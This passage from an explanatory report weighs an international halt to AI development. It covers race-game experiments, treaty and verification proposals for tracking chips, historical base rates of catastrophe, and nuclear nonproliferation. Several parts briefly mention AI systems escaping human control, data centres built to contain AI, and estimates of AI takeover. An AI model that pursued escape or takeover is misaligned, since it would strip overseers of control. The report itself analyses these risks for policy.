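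Trust complicates this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, and a 92 percent chance that the rival will never stop. In the paper's example, where a race leads to catastrophe after one unit of time on average, the outcome depends on how long detection takes:

- If detection takes more than about 2.3 units, the firms may manage to stop together on an agreed date, or they may race to ruin.
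- If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does.
- If it takes less than 0.6 units, stopping first is worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow quickly.

A moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore make matters worse. The problem in Armstrong's model is different, because there the danger comes from competitors knowing how capable their rivals are. An inspectorate would avoid much of both problems if it quickly reported whether a company had stopped but kept the company's technical progress confidential.

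Monitoring doesn't help if firms think the risk is small compared with the profits, because each then prefers to keep developing AI regardless of what its rival does. A race model from RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring faster development. Much therefore depends on how dangerous governments and companies think AI is.

### Groups that must avoid a shared loss

Laboratory games can test whether people cooperate when the models predict that they should. The best-known ones were designed with climate change in mind. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues gave €40 to each student in a group of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If the fund fell short, they lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version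 of the game.

A student who contributed a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. A student who gave nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent, so cooperation was clearly better only at the highest risk. Five of the ten groups reached the target at 90 percent, one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. A high risk of loss therefore encouraged cooperation, but half the groups still failed even though success would clearly have left their members better off.

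In a 2012 experiment with groups of ten, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a danger threshold affects cooperation. When players knew that they needed 150 contributions to avoid a loss, most groups cooperated, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Players who know the threshold can see that giving too little will cause the loss, but when it is uncertain, each contribution only slightly changes the odds, so players are tempted to leave the effort to others.

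AI resembles the second case, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. A treaty could partly make up for this by setting a legal limit that everyone can see, with predictable penalties for crossing it.

In other ways, these games are less like negotiations between governments over AI. The students had equal amounts of money and equal power, whereas the leading country would give up more than the others by halting AI. The students risked €40 and could not send inspectors or punish a cheat. Governments have advisers and years to negotiate, but they also have to satisfy voters and companies that profit from continued development. The games are better evidence about which conditions help cooperation than about how often governments would cooperate.

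### A laboratory version of the AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival technology companies in a race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency.

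The more often the winner had chosen unsafe development, the higher their risk of losing everything they had earned in the game. In the riskiest version, the chance was 90 percent for a winner who had chosen it every time and 45 percent for one who had chosen it half the time. The maximum was 60 percent in one of the other two versions and 10 percent in the other.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no significant difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either, but their opponent's behaviour did. If the opponent had just chosen unsafe development, a player who had been playing safe and was level in the race had nearly twice the odds of doing the same.

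The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another, and it depended on the player's action in the previous round. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and caution that the patterns do not prove cause and effect.

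This experiment leaves out shared loss, the feature that matters most for an AI catastrophe. Only the winner faced the danger, whereas Milinski's players all lost together. No experiment described here tests inspectors or a treaty in a race that risks a shared catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for human players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had several models play similar races and found that they responded differently to risk and to their opponents. Some could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the game, and rewording the same situation could change how they played.

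### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The first argument for an international halt is that a partial one would cause only a short delay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Either pause would mainly change when and in which country someone builds the dangerous system.

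Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have therefore drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead and almost every other country would join. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to build it safely.

The treaty's main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), both American and Chinese inspectors would have to agree to them on site. An international technical body could pause a run if it found the results alarming.

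These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the permitted compute, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the permitted amount. People could still use existing models.

The treaty would enforce these limits mainly by tracking chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

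The treaty also restricts research, though its drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability to about a third each year. After ten years at that rate, a developer would need 59,000 times less computation, so monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so interviews and whistleblowers could reveal most violations. Medical AI, self-driving cars and other specialised systems would remain legal.

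A country that suspected cheating could request an inspection at short notice. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans and could escalate, as a last resort, to cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, which the others could use to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

Deterrence would work better against a small country than against the two leaders. The treaty's governing council at first consists of the United States and China and decides unanimously, so either could presumably block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own sanctions, weapons or threat to resume development. A strike on a nuclear power's data centre could also start a war, which could itself be catastrophic. To limit this danger, the treaty requires countries to exhaust the alternatives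 before striking, except in emergencies, and to stop once the forbidden work stops.

### Plan A and a shared speed limit

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, proposes that the United States and China jointly limit the speed of AI development instead of halting it for a long period. In the scenario it imagines, the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the extra years to make it safe.

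*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains the agreement. Both governments take control of the supply of new chips and locate 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move these chips to licensed data centres that each side can audit. Companies still train and sell AI there, but the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause capability at about the level of the most gifted humans. The AI systems then work on safety research inside data centres designed to prevent their escape, until people trust them enough to go further.

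The plan assumes that both countries will cheat as much as they can. A government might hide the remaining 1.5 percent of chips and use them to develop a military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, so the open programme should solve the safety problem first. The main deterrent is that cheating would take too long to be useful, and the scenario's threat to destroy chips if the deal collapses adds to it.

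Countries would give up less under Plan A than under MIRI's treaty, but they would accept the danger of building very capable AI before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and his colleagues call automated alignment research an irresponsible gamble, because early AI systems may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help.

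### Secret projects and mutual suspicion

Both plans depend on finding nearly all the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, explains that an agreement's political prospects can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. The report describes workable ways to verify some agreements, even under pessimistic assumptions, but describes verification as less promising for others, such as detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

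Data centres are easier to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, favours checks on computing power because frontier AI requires it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and his colleagues, compares two ways to locate chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately but require access to the buildings, while devices on the chips could report their location remotely. Scher's group would start with inspections because they think an owner could evade the remote methods, for instance by refusing to update a chip's software.

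Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects Plan A's description of such checks as "trustless". Each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust that the other side was not using inspections to spy. Many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology will take one or two years to prepare. Under MIRI's staged approach, the two countries would test verification together before accepting binding limits.

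Scher and his colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary declarations and want each country to use its own intelligence agencies as well as the shared inspectors. China might also suspect that a freeze is meant to keep it behind. *Introducing Plan A* answers that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be in its favour. But that gives the United States a reason to refuse, and MIRI's researchers admit that their treaty would give up the American lead.

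Secret projects are harder to rule out. Scher and his colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, so it would not fall as factories produced new, monitored ones and the hidden 1.5 percent in Plan A became a smaller share of the total. Better algorithms would also make the hidden chips more useful. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by two-thirds each year, 1.5 percent of today's chips could do in about four years what all of them can do now. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on keeping the best new algorithms away from the secret project.

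*Additional Research for Plan A* reports that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Scher and his colleagues accept that leaders may have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

A country could also break the rules openly. Since both plans leave existing chips intact, a government that seized its own data centres could start a large training run before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would force such a country to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding. Scher and his colleagues decided against this because it would also end safe uses of AI, and they rely instead on early detection and a strong response.

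### How long an agreement would have to last

MIRI's researchers want a treaty that could last for decades, because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. *Introducing Plan A* argues that a long delay is itself dangerous. Arms control agreements break down, as the US-Russian nuclear treaty New START did before it expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also make secret projects easier. The essay therefore calls for finishing the work within a decade or two.

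Friedman's objection applies to both timetables. Inspectors can find out whether a state is breaking its promise, but they cannot give it a reason to keep it when its leaders, technology or relative power change. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, monitoring solves the coordination problem only while both sides believe that the danger outweighs the gain. Scher and his colleagues thought in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that to change if leaders understand the risk, perhaps after a crisis or near miss.

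The view that only an international halt would change the outcome goes further than MIRI's own argument. Scher and his colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. They reject it because it might not be enough and they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks alignment is easier, or who would accept a higher risk for the benefits of AI, could agree with their account of the race and still prefer a shorter pause.

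## How often large catastrophes have struck humanity, and what the rate says about AI

The value of a slowdown or a treaty depends on how likely a catastrophe is without one, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe that forecasters could use to estimate this. When forecasters face something new, they often start from a base rate, which is how often roughly similar events happened in the past, and adjust it for what is different now. They can estimate such a rate for catastrophes in general from history, which also includes many disasters that governments caused.

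### Eighty-five catastrophes

In *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt counted events from five Wikipedia lists, which cover wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters, and slavery and other forced labour. He kept every event that killed at least 0.1 percent of the people alive when it began. He left out genocides because they often happened during wars, whose death tolls already include them. He also considered technological disasters, but they killed far fewer people.

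This left 85 events: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. A stricter list has only the 17 events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1 percent of humanity, 11 of them since 1500. The table gives the figures from his draft of the post, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*.

| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |
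| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| Smallpox epidemic, Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and North Africa | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
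| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |

Eleven events in a little over 500 years give a rate of about 2 percent a year. Seven of the eleven killed between 1.1 and 1.3 percent of humanity, so modest corrections to the death tolls could change the rate substantially. The strict list omits the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961, although a common estimate of 30 million deaths, in a world of about 3 billion people, would put it at the 1 percent threshold.

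Steinhardt warns that many historical death tolls are guesswork. His longer list is also probably missing some early disasters, because records get better over time. The number of catastrophes on the list jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The true rate may therefore have been higher.

### From 1 percent of humanity to 10 percent

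No event since 1500 has killed anywhere near 10 percent of humanity, so the rate for catastrophes of that size has to come from extrapolation. Steinhardt found that among events killing at least 1 percent, frequency falls roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. Starting from 2 percent a year for a loss of 1 percent, the rule is

frequency per year = 0.02 × (1% / r)

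For r = 10 percent, this gives a rate of 0.002 per year, or one such catastrophe every 500 years. Over 25 years the cumulative hazard is 25 × 0.002 = 0.05, or a probability of about 5 percent.

If the rule holds, about a tenth of the 17 strict events, or 1.7, should have killed at least 10 percent of humanity. Two did: the Plague of Justinian, which killed about 15 percent in the 540s, and the Black Death, which killed about 27 percent between 1346 and 1353. But two events in 2,000 years is one per thousand years, half the rate that Steinhardt uses. With so few events, neither figure is reliable to within a factor of two.

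The rule fits smaller disasters less well. It predicts one event every five years that kills at least 0.1 percent of humanity, but the list has fewer than one a decade. Steinhardt thinks that either historians missed many of these events or the real curve has a different shape. If the curve has a different shape, the estimate for very large catastrophes could be wrong too.

### Ten more points for AI

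Steinhardt personally expects AI to raise the 25-year chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity from 5 percent to 15 percent, which would more than triple the hazard rate.

Steinhardt's reasons come from what the worst events had in common. Pathogens and invasive species copy themselves and adapt, and they do most harm to victims that have not evolved defences against them. Armies and empires can do great damage because they coordinate many people. AI software can copy itself and learn from new data, and AI systems might coordinate in much larger groups than the 150 or so people that evolution prepared humans for. AI could also cause political unrest by taking people's jobs, make surveillance easier, and speed up the development of engineered pathogens, though he admits that he may be double-counting these last dangers.

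He also gives reasons for a lower estimate. People have invented many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe of this kind by itself. AI might also help prevent famines, limit climate change, or make people prosperous enough to reduce unrest. He gives these points less weight because they apply to many technologies, whereas hardly any technology besides AI can copy itself, adapt and coordinate.

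The comparison with pathogens and armies is a good reason to expect AI to raise the rate, but the number 10 is Steinhardt's own judgment. The comparison is also incomplete, because a virus needs only a host to spread, while a frontier AI system needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which governments can find and control much more easily than a virus.

Even the base rate depends on whether time is measured in years or in economic growth. Steinhardt points out that the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous 1,900 years. If catastrophes occurred at a constant rate per doubling rather than per year, they should now be far more common per decade, and an AI-driven boom would make them more common still. He sees no sign of this in the data, but has not tested it in detail.

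### The calm since 1950

The longer list has far fewer entries after about 1950. It includes nine famines and five major wars from the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each from the second half, the Great Chinese Famine and the Korean War. The number of epidemics fell less, from two to one, and COVID-19 followed in 2019.

Part of the contrast comes from how terrible the first half of the century was. The list averages about one catastrophe a decade since 1500, so we would expect about seven since 1950, rather than the four just mentioned. If catastrophes came at random at a steady rate, the chance of four or fewer would be about one in six. Four would be more unusual if many early disasters are missing from the list, because the expected number would then be higher.

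Luck is especially hard to rule out for wars, because a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) imagines a United States where the average height is unchanged but heights are as unequal as the sizes of wars. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past a line of them would see long runs of tiny people and might conclude that giants no longer existed.

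Clauset tested whether the peace since the Second World War could be a run of that kind. To simulate histories in which the risk of a large war never changed, he kept the starting dates of the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and repeatedly drew new sizes for them at random. In reality, wars with more than about 27,000 battle deaths began every 6 years on average before 1940 and every 13 years afterwards. Yet 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the postwar one.

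By this test, the peace would have to last about another hundred years to be convincing evidence that the risk of war had changed. If it has not changed, the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War is 43 percent per century. Clauset claims only that the risk cannot have changed dramatically. He told Nautilus that a model that included who fought and why might settle the question somewhat sooner.

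The statisticians Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, using 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years. Wars that killed at least 20 million people came 252 years apart on average, or 73 years if past deaths are scaled up to today's population. Even with the shorter average, about a third of the gaps between such wars would exceed 80 years. Cirillo and Taleb recall that the historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote in 1858, after nearly forty years of peace, that war was in steady decline, but the next hundred years were the most murderous in history.

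Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object in *After the Hemoclysm* that Clauset's data make the nineteenth century look too peaceful. The data set counts a war from that period only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. As a result, it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 and leaves out the American Civil War.

Spagat and his co-authors use a broader list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. Wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year up to 1950 and about 0.8 a year afterwards. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few wars after 1950 would be less than 1 in 10,000. But the evidence of a decline is much weaker for the largest wars. Only 14 wars on the list killed more than 100,000 soldiers in battle, four of them after 1950.

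The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Wars in general have probably become rarer since 1950, but nobody can yet tell whether the most catastrophic ones have. The decline looks stronger when deaths are measured as a share of world population. Using that measure, *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a probability of at least 66 percent that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947.

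A fall in the number of small wars could still reduce the danger of a huge one. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that wars become very large because the fighting intensifies after they start. Civil wars tend to calm down once they are very large, but wars between states can keep escalating. If there were fewer wars, fewer would escalate this way, unless the remaining ones were more likely to do so. An institution could also reduce the scale of a war it failed to prevent, for instance by arranging a ceasefire before more countries join.

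### Institutions, technology or luck

If the decline is real, institutions explain only part of it. Spagat and colleagues think the United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Korean War how dangerous it was to change borders by force, and then managed their rivalry more carefully. They also credit United Nations peacekeeping, the end of most colonial wars and, later, the end of the Cold War. Peacekeeping is clearly the work of an institution, but the lesson of Korea was a change in what leaders believed, which institutions may have helped to preserve.

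Technology also reduced battle deaths, since better military medicine saved soldiers who would once have died of their wounds. Steinhardt attributes the calm among major powers to American dominance, which he fears is ending. Clauset says in a University of Colorado Boulder summary of his work (2018) that people shape particular wars, but that the international system moderates their effect on the long-run pattern. His view resembles the determinists' view of technology, although his data cannot rule out that an institution could change the pattern.

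Luck is a less convincing explanation for the fall in famines. If famines had continued at the rate of nine every 50 years, the chance of seeing only one in the second half of the century would be about 1 in 800. This calculation exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because it treats an unusually bad half-century as normal. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain the fall, and hopes the improvement will last.

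But plentiful food does not prevent a famine if a government stops people from getting it. In the years before the Great Chinese Famine, Mao Zedong's government forced farmers into communes and collected grain based on greatly exaggerated harvest reports. The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid large famines because newspapers report hunger early and voters punish governments that ignore it. If Sen is right, institutions and farming technology have both helped prevent famines.

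### States as causes of catastrophe

Governments and empires also caused many of the events on the list. Wars and forced labour account for 39 of the 85, and nearly all of these required organised groups that could command people and resources. Bad policy caused or worsened many of the famines. Human actions contributed to epidemics too. Spanish conquerors brought smallpox to Mexico, and across the Americas disease killed more people than fighting.

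Many of these disasters had several causes. Steinhardt describes how famine created the unrest that led to the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, and how drought, hunger and disease killed many of the rebellion's victims. How well a government handles a famine may therefore affect whether the famine leads to war or grows from a local disaster into a national one.

The 2 percent rate therefore already reflects the effects of institutions. It includes wars that states started, but not epidemics that quarantines stopped or famines that grain stores prevented. Nobody can separate out these effects to find how often catastrophes would have struck without institutions. The list of catastrophes does show that institutions can raise the probability of catastrophe as well as lower it.

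### Counting from the survivors' side

Survivors can record a catastrophe that kills 1 percent of humanity, but nobody would be left to record an extinction, so a long history of survival seems like weak evidence of safety.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) sets an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction using only the fact that modern humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the real risk is probably lower than that too.

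These limits also show that Steinhardt's 1/r rule cannot hold for extinction. At r = 100 percent, it gives a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, which is hard to reconcile with humanity's 200,000 years of survival. Extinction must have been much less likely than the rule implies, at least from the dangers our ancestors faced.

Survivor bias could distort these limits on the extinction rate, because even if most intelligent species died out early, any that survived to study their history would find no extinction in it. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this with several models. If a species develops science by chance, then in a very dangerous world the survivors will mostly be those that developed it early, so they will look back on a short history. Humans look back on a long one, which makes a high extinction rate unlikely. In the main model, correcting for the bias changes the limits by less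 than a factor of two.

The bias becomes severe only if intelligence always takes a fixed time to develop, close to the full 200,000 years. Every surviving species would then have the same long record, however dangerous its world had been. The paper calls a fixed development time implausible because evolution and culture both depend partly on chance.

None of this applies to dangers people have created recently. The world has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, but it would have had about a 9 percent chance of doing so even if the yearly risk of extinction were 3 percent. Cirillo and Taleb remark that nobody would be having this discussion if there had been a nuclear war in 1960. Humanity has hardly any record of surviving alongside AI systems able to escape human control.

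### How climate shaped an extinction it did not cause

Humanity has never gone extinct, so examples of extinction have to come from other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly 34 percent of mammals died out, compared with about 4 percent expected at the normal background rate. According to Steinhardt, the losses were 5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, but 67 percent in Australia and nearby islands, where they had not.

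The climate was changing in the same period, and scientists long argued about whether humans or climate mattered more. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Koch and Barnosky, who concluded that humans caused the extinctions in many parts of the world, through hunting and perhaps by damaging habitats. They found that climate change influenced "the timing, geography, and perhaps magnitude" of the extinctions. They thought a mass extinction of large animals was very unlikely without humans, though some species might have survived longer if the climate had not changed.

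Similarly, even if institutions could not prevent an AI catastrophe, they might influence when it came, which countries suffered most and how many people died. A delay could also help humans more than it helped hunted animals such as mammoths, because humans could use the time to invent defences.

The analogy understates the importance of institutions in one respect. Companies and governments create advanced AI, and their choices help determine what kind, whereas a changing climate did not create human hunters. Institutions are therefore part of the main cause as well as an influence on its effects.

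Steinhardt also explains that most predators do not wipe out their prey because they starve when it becomes rare, which lets the prey recover. Humans escaped this limit because they could eat many other things. AI systems still rely on people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, so an AI system that destroyed humanity today would probably not last long. That protection will weaken as machines take over more of this work.

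### Reference classes for an AI takeover

Steinhardt's base rate covers catastrophes of every kind. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zachary Freitas-Groff looks for a more specific starting point in six reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. Where possible, he uses each class to estimate how likely extinction would be over 50 years and how much of humanity's resources AI would come to control.

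The table gives his weighted averages, which do not all measure the same thing. The figure for products is the share with a serious defect, and the second figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society.

| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Resources controlled, or society transformed |
|---|---|---|
| A more intelligent species appears | 6.7% of species | 6% |
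| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% | – |
| Governments and companies compared with individuals | – | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | – |

The estimated risk that a new invention will cause human extinction depends heavily on the method. No invention has ever done so, so a simple count gives a risk of zero. Freitas-Groff instead uses a standard statistical formula that starts at 50 percent and lowers the estimate with each harmless invention. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk for the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). This is about 6 percent after seven inventions and about 0.6 percent after 80, so the result depends on how inventions are counted, such as whether every new type of nuclear weapon counts separately.

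Depending on how he combines the classes, he estimates a chance of 0.01 to about 17 percent that AI causes human extinction by 2070. His range for AI taking control of the resources that people now hold is much higher, at 5 to 60 percent. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of power, should lie between the two.

Critics of this method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep offering comparisons that suit its argument. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones produce a high or low estimate. Someone who gives more weight to what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such probabilities as highly misleading.

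A government can't decide how much to spend on safety from a range as wide as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range is still evidence against being certain that the danger is negligible or that disaster is inevitable. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and offers the figures as a starting point for further adjustment.

### Whether people are the greater danger

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in the essay *I, for One, Welcome Our Robot Overlords* that people are a greater danger than AI. The historical record gives this view some support. People fought every war on Steinhardt's list and enslaved every victim of forced labour, while no AI system has caused anything comparable.

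The comparison is not quite fair. Human rulers have had armies for thousands of years, while AI systems have never had that kind of power, so the AI systems' clean record means little. Comparing how humans and AI systems behave when they have similar power would be more informative, but history contains no such cases.

A more basic reply is that AI adds to the danger from people instead of replacing it. Dictators and terrorists will still exist, and they can use AI to do more harm. The world also faces the new danger that AI systems escape control.

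AI could still make the world safer overall if it reduced the older dangers enough, perhaps by improving harvests, speeding up vaccines or helping inspectors verify treaties. Steinhardt puts the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 5 percent over 25 years from all causes other than AI, and he expects AI to add 10 points. On his figures, AI would raise the total risk even if it eliminated every other cause. Someone who thinks AI adds just one point could conclude that it lowers the total risk, because it would then only have to cut the older risks by more than a fifth.

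AI could completely replace the danger from human rulers only if those rulers lost the power to start wars and run police states. They could accept limits on that power while voters and courts still controlled the AI systems that enforced the limits. If nobody could control those systems, the rulers would have lost their power through the irreversible loss of control that Gan counts as a catastrophe.

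## What controls on nuclear, biological and other dangerous technologies achieved

The long-run rate of catastrophes cannot show what any single institution achieved. The history of particular technologies is more informative, because governments have spent decades trying to control several that could kill millions of people. Judging what those controls achieved still requires an estimate of what would have happened without them. Scientists can model this for the ozone layer, but for nuclear weapons researchers can only compare countries or reconstruct decisions. States hid so much of their work on biological weapons that even what they had done stayed unclear for years.

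### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President John F. Kennedy that at least eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade. A month later Kennedy warned the public that there could be 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) now counts nine.

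The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear plants to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers that have joined promise to work towards disarmament.

The gap between Kennedy's warning and the outcome does not measure the treaty's effect, because the forecasts were poor. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) finds that early forecasters mostly looked at which countries could build a bomb and neglected which of them wanted one. Canada, for instance, was hostile to the idea, though by one estimate it had been able to build a bomb since 1957. *Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) argues that American experts and officials shared a single view of the nuclear past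 and future. If so, the agreement between their forecasts is only weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

In a 1975 study, CIA analysts expected policy to change only the timing of nuclear proliferation. They named ten countries with the potential and the motive to build nuclear explosives, and thought the most realistic aim was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts". Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build the bomb, and South Africa dismantled its weapons around 1990. Half a century after the study, the other eight, including Iran, have still not built one.

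Researchers have tried to isolate the treaty's effect on proliferation statistically. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the study CSIS considers the most credible, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated that a country outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a member.

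If those rates stayed constant, 75 percent of non-members would try to acquire nuclear weapons within twenty years, but only 20 percent of members. The average time before an attempt would be 15 years for non-members and 88 years for members. At a constant rate, every country would eventually try, so the treaty would only postpone the attempt unless the country's motive faded in the meantime.

The treaty's effect is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing, so members would look more restrained even if the treaty did nothing. Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore compared countries that were similar in other ways, including their estimated likelihood of joining, but they could not match countries on ambitions that governments kept secret. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that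 a treaty can attract countries already willing to comply and still restrain its members, so proof that it attracts such countries does not rule out a restraining effect.

Iraq was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors missed. The 1991 Gulf War, fought over Kuwait, stopped the programme after the treaty had failed to. The victors then found a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a weapon. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Iraq may have been less than a year from a test.

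Until 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the facilities a country declared were peaceful. They then began to look for undeclared facilities as well, and 133 countries have accepted a protocol that gives them wider powers. Inspectors still largely missed a Syrian site that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years before its first nuclear test, which suggests that it found inspections an obstacle.

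The NPT has no enforcement mechanism, so other countries have to act on what inspectors find. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) attributes the small number of nuclear states to treaties combined with sanctions and American promises to defend allies. The treaty has probably made proliferation less likely, but nobody can say by how much, and the arrangement is under strain. The 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) describes Iran, which is at war with the United States, as undecided about staying in the treaty.

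### Fewer warheads

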